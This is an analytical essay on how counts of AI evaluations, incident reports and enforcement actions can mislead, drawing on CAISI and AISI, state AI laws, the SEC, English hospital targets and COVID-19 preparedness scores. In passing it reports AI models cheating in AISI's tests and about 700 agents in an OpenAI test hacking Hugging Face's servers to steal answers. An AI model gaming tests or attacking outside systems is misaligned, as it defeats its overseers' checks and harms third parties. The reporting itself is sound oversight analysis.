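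The same work can also produce very different totals. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment counts as one evaluation if the unit is a report, five if it is a model, since the results table includes four others for comparison, and 44 if it is a score. AISI and CAISI can each include the Kimi K3 assessment in their own totals, and adding those totals would then count it twice. CAISI's September 2025 DeepSeek evaluation covered several models in one report. Along with test results, its findings included market research showing that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January (NIST, 2025).

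Repeating a test doesn't always give the same result. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the assessment of GLM-5.2, with a stated error of 0.9 points, and 24% as a comparison model in the Kimi K3 assessment. A difference in set-up probably explains the gap, which is small but equal to about a third of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2.

A team's findings also depend on what it was looking for. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can measure everything the models can do. Testing these versions gives it less chance, or none, to find ways around the safeguards. CAISI may also have given other officials findings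 that no company would publish. Another possible reason is that AISI, with almost six times the money, has better testers.

Models also sometimes cheat in AISI's tests, the institute reported in July 2026, which lowers what a completed test proves.

### Incident reports under state laws

The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to report accidents, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and sooner if someone's life is at risk.

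The definition is narrow. The National Law Review reports that it covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or loss of control over the model, if either kills or injures someone. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. According to a California Assembly analysis, a risk is catastrophic if it would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

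California does not appear to have published any count of the reports it has received. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual anonymised summary from January 2027, so the first official count should arrive soon. The state is still deciding how to implement much of the law, a process that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines.

A low number in that first summary would be hard to interpret. In the summer of 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, AI agents attacked the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, to try to steal the answers. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, that about 700 agents took part. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold"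 for a report. California's count will therefore not include one of the best-known AI incidents of the year, even if every developer obeys the law.

Cal OES explains that large developers must also send it routine summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. If five developers kept to the three-month schedule, the office would receive 20 summaries a year, regardless of how much risk they reported.

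New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to write and publish a safety protocol and, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Because developers will have three days to investigate before reporting rather than 15, New York will probably receive more reports that turn out to be minor. The two states' totals could differ for that reason alone, even though mostly the same companies will report to both.

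Developers write the incident reports in both states, so the number a state receives depends on how many accidents companies have, how well they notice them and how honest they are. Officials produce an output only when they investigate a report, and a state could receive 50 reports and investigate none.

### Why enforcement steps cannot be added up

Enforcement usually happens in stages. A regulator first asks a company for information, as the AI Office did in August. If the answers suggest a breach, it can open a formal proceeding, in which it tells the company what it suspects and the company replies. It can then order the company to correct the problem, and it can impose a fine. An information request may take a few days to write, but a fine can take years, and the regulator may have to defend it in court.

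Suppose two regulators each take ten enforcement steps. The first sends ten information requests, reads the answers and closes all ten files. The second sends four requests, opens three proceedings, issues two corrective orders and imposes one fine. The first may have found that all ten companies obey the law, or it may have been unwilling to confront them. The second has dealt with only four companies, and the one it fined probably accounts for four of the ten steps, because that case went through every stage.

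Giving enforcement steps different weights wouldn't help much, since nobody can say how many information requests are worth one fine. A request that leads a company to fix a dangerous feature within a week may do more good than a fine imposed five years later. A regulator that wants outsiders to understand its work can publish a separate count for each type of step, along with the number of companies involved.

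It isn't always clear what these counts should include. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A private group's accusation is not an enforcement step, although it may lead to one.

Counts can also understate what a government does when it acts under a law that isn't about AI. On 12 June, according to CSIS, the US government used export controls to block all non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable. This was one of the most forceful actions any government took against an AI company in 2026, but it would not appear in a count of steps taken under AI laws. It would not appear among CAISI's outputs either, since Transformer found that the centre's tests seemed to have had little influence on the decision.

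### How CAISSI's reports disappeared

CAISI's public output shrank during 2026. On 1 May it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (cited in Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

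The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments both came out after that, in July, so the order seems at first to have allowed reports on Chinese models. Those reports then stopped too, and in late November the newest assessment on the centre's NIST page was still the one for GLM-5.2.

The contents of the reports had already changed by then. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. Neither July report includes such a test, although the administration's AI Action Plan asks the centre to study the question and publish "as appropriate". A count of reports would not show this loss, because it includes each report whatever tests it contains.

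Congress first raised questions in June, although the Associated Press dates them to August. Ted Budd, a senator from the president's own Republican party, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supports the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure but asks the officials to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argues that open findings help other researchers, and that the reports on DeepSeek let American businesses avoid unsafe models.

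Five Democratic senators followed with a letter on 3 August, as the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reported. The letter, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), is more about how the government limits access to advanced models than about CAISI itself. The senators ask for the public process and standards that officials use to judge a model, and they request an unclassified reply within 30 days.

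On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary what justified the block on CAISSI's assessment reports and the centre's removal of documents about its testing agreements. He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and requested answers by 1 September (Khanna, 2026). In November, the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre from the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried.

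The rules for testing are also secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. It later declined to give a nonprofit key documents about the framework that the group had sued for, despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

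CAISSI published no assessments after July, although two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that month that its testing and research were continuing as before. Some of the work may also have moved elsewhere. An executive order of 2 June required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, while CAISSI's mission is to lead unclassified evaluations. A count of published assessments can't show whether the work ended, became secret or moved to another agency.

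How much this matters depends on what the reports were for. An official with a security clearance can use a secret assessment as easily as a public one, but a business choosing between an American and a Chinese model can't use a secret one at all.

Budgets give some evidence of whether a centre is still testing models. Congress sets CAISI's funding in public, and a centre that is still spending money on testers is probably still testing something. A count of completed evaluations would be better evidence. CAISI's figure of more than 40 included tests of unreleased models, so the centre could update it without publishing any results.

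## When does a count of enforcement or evaluations mislead?

An honest, carefully defined count of enforcement actions can still mislead, because companies respond to the regulator. If they expect to be caught, fewer will break the rules, and the regulator will have fewer violations to find.

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1974) models this response by assuming that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time on something else. A higher chance of conviction lowers the expected gain, so offences fall. As a rough measure of what police and courts do, Becker multiplies the number of offences, *O*, by the share that end in conviction, *p*. Better policing raises *p* and lowers *O*, so the number of offences that end in conviction can rise or fall.

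For AI rules, the number of offences is the number of releases that the rules cover, *N*, times the share of them that break the rules, *v*(*p*). If each breach that the regulator catches leads to one action, the expected number of actions a year is

*E* = *N* × *p* × *v*(*p*).

Suppose that *N* is 20 and *v*(*p*) = 0.5*e*^(−4*p*). Half of all releases would break the rules if nobody checked, and the share would fall as checking improved. The 4 is a guess, because nobody has measured how strongly AI developers respond to the risk of detection.

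| Chance of catching a breach | Breaches a year | Expected actions a year | Breaches missed a year | Chance of a year with no actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 8.6 | 0.33 | 8.3 | 72% |
| 10% | 6.7 | 0.67 | 6.0 | 51% |
| 25% | 3.7 | 0.92 | 2.8 | 40% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.68 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 72% |

Enforcement records alone can fail to distinguish a weak regulator from a strong one. A regulator that catches about 4% of breaches and one that catches 80% can both take about one action every three years, but the first misses more than eight breaches a year and the second misses about one every 12 years.

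The count peaks when the regulator catches 25% of breaches, and beyond that point a better regulator takes fewer actions. In general, the peak comes where a 1% rise in the chance of detection cuts breaches by 1%. With *v*(*p*) = *v*₀*e*^(−*kp*), this happens at *p* = 1/*k*. If *k* were 1 or less, the count would keep rising until the regulator caught every breach, and it would be a fair guide to the regulator's strength.

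For ordinary crime, more convictions seem to be a sign of better policing, other things being equal. Becker cites studies of seven serious felonies in the United States, which generally found that a 1% rise in the chance of conviction cut offences by less than 1%, so total convictions would rise. AI developers may respond more strongly than burglars do because they have lawyers to work out the odds, but this is a guess.

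### When the inspector also chooses

Becker's model assumes that the authorities set the chance of detection. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, also model how the inspector reacts. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to work on arms control in the 1960s and lists later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus (2004) replies in *Applications of Inspection Games* that a lone inspector would easily pay for himself through fines, because many passengers would travel without a ticket, while inspectors who checked everyone would collect no fines.

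Let *f* be the fare, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of checking one passenger, and suppose that passengers and inspectors think only of money. Passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging when the expected fine equals the fare, which happens when inspectors check a share *f*/*F* of passengers. Inspectors are indifferent between checking and not checking when the expected fine equals the cost of the check, which happens when a share *c*/*F* of passengers dodge. When both conditions hold, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

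In a made-up example, the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and a check costs €1.50. Inspectors check 5% of passengers, 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare, and the inspectors issue 1.25 fines per 1,000 passengers. If a better ticket reader halves the cost of a check, inspectors still check 5% of passengers, but only 1.25% dodge. The number of fines halves because the inspectors have become more efficient.

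AI regulators do not depend on fines for income, so Avenhaus's model of an arms-control treaty, in which the inspector mainly wants the other side to obey, is a closer match. A state that cheats gains *d* if it goes undetected and loses *s* if the inspector catches it, so it obeys when the chance of detection is above *d*/(*d* + *s*). That threshold is 50% if the penalty equals the gain, and 20% if the penalty is four times the gain. Above the threshold the state does not cheat, so the inspector's count of violations is zero, as it would also be if the inspector never looked.

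### Why one or two actions a year prove little

Chance variation makes low counts even harder to interpret. If actions occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none is *e*^(−*E*). The last column of the table gives that probability for each regulator. Even the regulator with the highest expected count takes no action in 40% of years. The 4% and 80% regulators would each have about a 20% chance of going five years without an action.

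Somewhat busier regulators have the same problem. Suppose one regulator averages one action a year and another averages two. The less active one will record at least as many actions as the other in 39% of years, and it still has a 12% chance of doing so over a five-year period. If the AI Office finishes its first full year of enforcement powers in August 2027 without issuing a fine, that will only rule out an average above three fines a year, at 95% confidence.

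The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, takes hundreds of enforcement actions a year, so luck affects its count much less. The total fell from 868 in fiscal 2016 to 754 in fiscal 2017, as the law professor Urska Velikonja reported in *Behind the Annual SEC Enforcement Report*. If the actions were independent and the underlying rate had not changed, the difference between the two years would have had a standard deviation of about 40, so a fall of 114 was probably not luck. But the SEC cites its total when it asks Congress for money, which gives its staff a reason to raise the total.

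### What pressure does to a measure

The British economist Charles Goodhart drew a general rule from his government's failure to control inflation through money supply targets. Goodhart's law, as Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control, because people change their behaviour when they know what their data are for. In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law, which adds that using a measure for control also distorts the work being measured. Goodhart's law applies when a testing team pads its count with trivial tests. Campbell's law also applies if the padding leaves the team less time to study dangerous models.

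A count can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, an employee divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

In a much simplified version, the employee spends a share *t* of the week on a measured task and the rest on an unmeasured one, cares equally about both, and gets an extra reward of weight *w* for the measured one. If the employee's satisfaction is (1 + *w*) ln *t* + ln(1 − *t*), the best *t* is (1 + *w*)/(2 + *w*). With no extra reward, the employee splits the week evenly. With *w* = 1 the employee spends 67% of it on the measured task, and with *w* = 8, 90%. The distortion depends on the tasks competing for time. If doing one makes the other easier, rewarding one can help both.

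At AISI or CAISI, running existing tests competes with building new ones for staff time. Running an existing test on a new model adds one to the count within weeks, while building a replacement for a test that has become too easy adds nothing until someone uses it. A director whose budget depended on the count would have a reason to put most of the staff on running old tests. The institute would then learn less each year, even though every evaluation it counted was genuine.

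Bevan and Hood describe another effect, documented in studies of Soviet factories, where planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. A sensible factory director therefore beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. If Congress set CAISI's target for evaluations in the same way, the center's staff would have a reason to hold some back for the following year.

### How the SEC's total grew by half

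*Reporting Agency Performance* (Velikonja, 2016) reviewed 9,679 enforcement actions that the SEC listed for fiscal years 2000 to 2014. The SEC's reported annual total rose by 50% over the period, from 503 to 755.

The SEC counted legal proceedings, and one piece of misconduct can lead to several. In May 2013 it sued an Atlanta attorney, Robert Gist, for defrauding customers of at least $5.4 million. It then opened one proceeding to bar him from the securities industry and another to stop him from practising before the commission. He appears in that year's figures as three actions and three defendants. In 2014 a single investigation into a man who had set up 20 supposed mining companies produced 20 actions, one for each company.

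Without these follow-on cases, and a few that the SEC filed in two places at once, the total rose by 31%, from 388 to 507. Much of the remaining growth came from cases against companies that had failed to file their regular reports. The SEC used to bring about ten of these a year, but from 2010 it brought more than 100 a year. The companies are usually empty shells that never reply, the SEC doesn't have to prove intent, and the only sanction is to cancel the registration of their shares.

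| SEC actions, fiscal 2014 | Number |
|---|---|
| Follow-on and duplicate cases | 248 |
| Late-filing cases | 112 |
| All other cases | 395 |
| Total reported | 755 |

Velikonja found that the "other" cases had stayed roughly flat since 2002. Whether SEC enforcement grew therefore depends on whether one counts the late filings. They are new violations, and dealing with them does some good, since fraudsters use the shares of dormant companies to cheat investors. Enforcement has grown 31% since 2000 if they are included, but there has been almost no growth since 2002 if they are not. Some follow-on cases aren't double counting either. In 2014, about a third of them followed a criminal conviction or another agency's action, with no earlier SEC case against the same person. Velikonja thinks SEC staff had been searching criminal records for people to ban.

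The SEC's double counting of follow-on cases hid some trends and exaggerated others. In 2008 the SEC announced a record 61 insider trading cases. Without the follow-on cases there were 44, fewer than in 2002 or 2003. It also reported a 45% rise in market manipulation cases that year, when the true rise was 53%. Totals of fines ordered can also mislead. The SEC ordered $4.17 billion in penalties in fiscal 2014 and collected about half.

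Velikonja says she has no evidence that the SEC split cases to raise its total. More often, it split them because some defendants had settled and others had not. The timing of some easy cases is more suspicious. Until 2013 the SEC brought one or two cases a year under Rule 105, which restricts bets against a share just before a public offering and does not require proof of intent. In 2013 and 2014 it brought several dozen, most of them in September, the last month of its fiscal year.

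The SEC's enforcement director disagreed with several observations in Velikonja's study, according to Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015). But about a month after Velikonja circulated a draft, the SEC began reporting follow-on cases separately.

### Hitting the target in English hospitals

The SEC mostly counted real events more than once. Staff in the English health service, who were under heavier pressure, sometimes changed the records or even the care. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each hospital and ambulance service, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers whose organisations did badly risked public shaming and dismissal, an approach Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror".

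Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some reached only 40% in that time, and by March 2003 even the worst reached nearly 70%.

Some of the reported improvement was not real. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also had some freedom to decide which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classified that way ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering, which tied up the ambulances. In 2002, auditors spot-checked waiting lists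 at 41 hospital organisations and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

Tasks without a target suffered, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

In their *BMJ* article *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood point out that when an organisation reports meeting its targets, neither the government nor the public can tell whether it neglected whatever nobody measured, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or falsified the figures. They cannot say how common gaming was, because nobody audited the data systematically.

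Companies could game AI incident reporting in a similar way. A company that needs more than the 72 hours New York allows could take longer to decide that an event was an incident, and its reports would all still arrive on time.

### People can fake inputs and laws too

Counts of resources can also mislead. When English emergency departments knew which period the government would measure, some brought in extra staff for it, so a headcount taken then would have overstated their usual staffing. Hospitals also had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours. Some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, which would have inflated a bed count.

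Authorised funding can also mislead. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed a law that authorised $2.25 billion for the SEC for 2015, but the agency received $1.5 billion.

Formal indicators are probably the easiest to satisfy without doing the work, which is why Manning and Holt distrust them. The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock have studied governments that copy the laws, job titles and organisation charts of successful institutions without acquiring their abilities. They call this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless animals that have evolved to look like dangerous ones. They argue that copying persists because donors and other outsiders can see a new anti-corruption agency and reward the government for it, but can't easily see whether the agency would investigate a minister.

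A government could set up an AI safety institute, appoint a director, publish a mission statement and sign agreements with developers without employing anyone able to test a frontier model. The country would still appear in a list of those that have such an institute.

Inputs are harder to inflate than counts of enforcement or evaluations. An agency can easily report one case as three, but to report 200 staff it has to pay 200 people, or at least stretch the definition of staff.

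### When imperfect targets still work

English patients did wait less, despite the gaming. By March 2003 almost no patients in England were waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not have star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of those on the waiting list were waiting that long. Wales is an especially useful comparison because, according to *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009), it had similar policies, hospital structures and resources to England before 2001. After that, the main difference was what happened to hospitals that failed. An account of Bevan's research by LSE, his own university, quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that targets and terror worked in England.

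Patient surveys are better evidence, because patients had no star rating to protect. In the year to March 2003, 69% of patients surveyed said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department. Two years later 77% did, while the official figure was 96%. If the surveys are comparable, hospitals improved but also overstated their performance by a wide margin. The surveys don't show what happened to care that had no target.

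Waiting times were a good target because patients care about the wait itself. A target for enforcement actions or evaluations is riskier, since nobody wants an evaluation for its own sake. A new AI body may still benefit from a target of ten evaluations in its first year, because it would have to hire testers, negotiate access to models and get a system running. The same target would do less for AISI, which has already done all of this.

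### Safeguards

Publishing the number of inspections beside the number of actions would be an easy improvement. In the example at the start, suppose that the regulators inspect releases at random and find every breach in the releases they inspect. Both take the same number of actions, but the weak regulator makes fewer than one inspection a year and finds a breach in 43% of them, while the strong one makes 16 a year and finds a breach in 2%. Readers could easily tell the two apart from the inspection figures.

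Velikonja notes that the SEC never said how many of its formal investigations led to any action. The number of investigations it opened each year had more than doubled since 2009, but the number of actions had not, and its statistics did not explain why. Agencies can also manipulate a rate by excluding cases from the denominator. The US futures market regulator reported that it cooperated with other authorities in 100% of its investigations, but it had counted only the cases it referred to them.

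Cases also differ in importance. The SEC's enforcement staff objected to giving a late-filing case the same weight as one about serious misconduct. Velikonja would sort cases by type and seriousness and report follow-on cases separately.

Someone also has to check the figures. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the SEC had written procedures for recording its enforcement data but none for the statistics it published, and the SEC agreed to write some. Bevan and Hood go further, recommending independent audits of performance data and in-person visits. They note that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely leave without a useful tip from a member of staff.

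Bevan and Hood would also keep some of the monitoring unpredictable, as with speed cameras that may or may not be switched on. This seems to conflict with Avenhaus, who shows that an arms inspector can do better by credibly announcing how strict the tests will be, because the announcement itself leads the other side to obey. A regulator can do both by publishing how often and how strictly it inspects while keeping secret whom it will inspect next.

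To reduce this pressure, Velikonja also recommends that Congress fund the SEC for several years at a time, stop threatening to cut its budget when it brings fewer cases, and have someone outside the agency choose the indicators. She also wants agencies to release their raw data, as American banking regulators, which do not depend on Congress for annual funding, already do. CAISI does depend on Congress for annual funding, so a count of its evaluations is likely to come under the same pressure as the SEC's case total if Congress starts using it to set the agency's budget.

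An outside audit could also measure breaches directly. If auditors thoroughly checked ten of the 20 releases in the example, chosen at random, they would find no breach about 81% of the time under the strong regulator and about 0.4% of the time under the weak one. One year of auditing would therefore distinguish two regulators that enforcement counts could never distinguish. The auditors would need access to the models and the companies' records, which only the developers or a law could give them.

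## Did preparedness scores predict how countries coped with COVID-19?

The most direct way to test an indicator is to record it before an emergency and compare it with what happens. AI has had too few emergencies for this, but public health has had COVID-19. In October 2019, shortly before the disease appeared, three organisations scored 195 countries on how well they could handle an epidemic. Researchers have argued since then about whether the scores predicted anything.

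### What the index measured

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced the scores in the *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019). The index has 140 questions in six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, health system, compliance with international norms, and risk environment. Risk environment covers political, social and environmental conditions that make a country more vulnerable.

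Scores run from 0 to 100, and anything above 66.6 is in the top tier. The average country scored 40.2, and the 60 high-income countries averaged only 51.9. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by Britain (77.9), the Netherlands (75.6), Australia (75.5) and Canada (75.3). New Zealand tied for 35th place with 54.0.

The index mixes input, formal and output indicators. The inputs include the size of a country's epidemiology workforce and its number of hospital beds. The formal indicators include a national emergency plan and an agreement with neighbouring countries on health emergencies. The outputs include vaccination rates and exercises in which officials practise the emergency plan. Cameron and colleagues deliberately included several questions about whether a country regularly tests its abilities. Some scores, such as those for inequality and government effectiveness, fit none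 of these types because they describe the country as a whole. A poor result for the index would therefore not show that inputs in particular are bad predictors.

The analysts used only public information, so a country with good laboratories and poor documentation could score low. They asked all 195 governments to check the data, and 16 responded.

There was some reason to expect the scores to predict how countries would cope. PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, had found that the share of deaths caused by communicable diseases was 4.8% lower for each extra 10 points on the index. But rich countries score well and have fewer such deaths anyway.

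### Early studies found the opposite

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, on their COVID-19 record up to 15 May 2020. The ranking was based on the average of each country's ranks for cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand people and recovery rate. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd, Britain 35th and the Netherlands last. The correlation between this ranking and the index ranking was −0.41, on a scale from −1 to 1, so countries that the index ranked higher tended to do worse.

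Some of the recovery data were poor. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124%, which is impossible, and Norway's was 0.39%, presumably because Norway did not record most recoveries. Recovery rates made up a quarter of each country's result.

Other early studies used simpler outcomes and reached similar conclusions. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found a correlation of +0.31 between the index and deaths per million, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have slightly more deaths. The correlation was +0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Aitken and colleagues (2020) reported in their paper's title that the index predicted the burden of COVID-19, "but in the opposite direction".

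These studies covered only the first few months, and the results depended heavily on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and Britain. The correlation between index scores and deaths per person was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. These countries have fairly similar populations and death records, so the early result may mostly reflect where the virus arrived first.

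### How under-reporting and age reverse the result

Worldwide comparisons have two further problems. A country needs tests, doctors and a working death registry to report a COVID-19 death, and the index gives points for such things. Higher-scoring countries therefore report a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths. They also tend to be richer and to have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed old people.

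Suppose country A is well prepared and country B is not, and each has 10 million people. People over 65 make up 20% of A's population and 5% of B's. In a reference country, the virus kills 10 in every 1,000 people over 65 and 0.5 in every 1,000 younger people. At those rates, A would have 24,000 deaths and B would have 9,750. A actually has 18,000 deaths and reports 75% of them, while B has 15,000 and reports 9%.

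| | Country A (well prepared) | Country B (poorly prepared) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths per 100,000 people | 135 | 13.5 |
| Actual deaths per 100,000 people | 180 | 150 |
| Deaths expected from age structure, per 100,000 | 240 | 97.5 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.54 |

Judged by reported deaths, country A seems to have done ten times worse than country B. Correcting for under-reporting reduces the gap to 20%. After also adjusting for age, country B did about twice as badly as country A.

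The reporting rates in this example are realistic. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. The paper also makes the two corrections one at a time, using deaths in the first 300 days and adjusting for national income. A 10% higher index score was associated with 9% more reported deaths. When the paper used estimated actual deaths instead, the same increase in score was associated with 1% fewer deaths, which is practically no difference. When it also adjusted for age, the figure was 10% fewer deaths, although the margin of error just reached zero.

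### How strong is the corrected result?

The main study in the index's favour is Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, which covers 183 countries. Its outcome measure is excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what would be normal. This avoids having to diagnose COVID-19. For each country, the researchers calculated

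*CMR* = *D* / Σ(*u*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ),

where *D* is excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, *u*ᵢ is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country. This comparative mortality ratio (CMR) is the last row of the table above, with the United States as the reference country.

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so the index accounted for about 15% of the variation between countries. The researchers used the 2021 edition, which has 171 questions, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results. The United States had the highest score, but even after the adjustment, 40 of the 57 high-income countries had a lower mortality ratio.

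The result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are right. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre, and the relation disappeared when they substituted those of the WHO or *The Economist*. For countries that score below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Most of these countries lack reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models based on other facts about each country. If those facts overlap with what the index measures, the model creates part of the correlation. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too heavily on reported deaths. This is plausible, but settling it would require better death records.

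The statistics are also weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. Because the researchers tested 57 measures, they set a strict threshold for significance, a *p*-value of 0.0009. The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real relation. After they allowed for income, the *p*-value for the overall index was 0.0015, just above that threshold. Two of the eight authors, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped lead the 2019 index.

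Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided most of the missing data by studying only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. They divided excess deaths by the number of deaths each country would normally have, which partly corrects for age. Countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But within advanced and emerging economies separately, the relation was weaker and not significant in most years. The index could be used to distinguish the two groups, but it would have been little help in predicting whether Denmark or Belgium would cope better.

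The index's defenders reply that it wasn't designed to forecast. Rose, Paterra and colleagues, in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, describe it as an inventory of the resources a country could use, which can't show whether its leaders will use them. This description is fair, but it limits what the scores can be used for. Ledesma and colleagues make the same point, yet also say their results confirm that preparedness reduces deaths. If a correlation of −0.39 counts as evidence for the index, the studies that found no correlation must count as evidence against it.

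### Trust as a rival predictor

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries up to September 2021. They analysed infection rates and death rates among infected people separately, because preventing infections and treating patients are different jobs. They adjusted infection rates for factors including season, altitude, income and population density, and death rates for factors including age, body weight and smoking. They then tested 28 measures that governments can influence.

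The Global Health Security Index, the Joint External Evaluation and their components had no meaningful relation with either outcome. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low preparedness scores but did well on both outcomes.

Trust predicted infection rates better than preparedness scores did. Countries where more people said that most people can be trusted had fewer infections, as did countries with more trust in government. Trust in other people accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infection rates, and trust in government for 7.4%. If the relation is causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%. Neither kind of trust was clearly related to the share of infected people who died. That would make sense if trust reduces infections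 by making people more willing to keep their distance and wear masks, which does little for someone already in hospital.

The trust surveys date from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after the pandemic had begun and may have trusted their government more because it handled the pandemic well. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids this problem by using American surveys from 2002 to 2018, and also links higher trust to fewer deaths. Trust therefore seems to be a real predictor, though the 40% figure is probably too precise to take literally. Most of the variation in infection rates remains unexplained.

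Bollyky and colleagues also used IHME's estimates, so the choice of death figures does not explain why their findings differ from those of Ledesma and colleagues. The disagreement probably comes from differences in method. Ledesma and colleagues studied total deaths and adjusted for age and income, while Bollyky and colleagues split the outcome in two and adjusted for many more factors. Some of those adjustments may have removed real effects of preparedness, for example if better-prepared countries also had healthier populations.

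### Did tested abilities predict better than plans?

Ledesma and colleagues also report results for the index's individual sub-scores, so we can compare kinds of indicator. The classification in the table is approximate, because some sub-scores combine several questions. A negative correlation means that countries with higher sub-scores tended to have fewer deaths, after adjusting for age structure.

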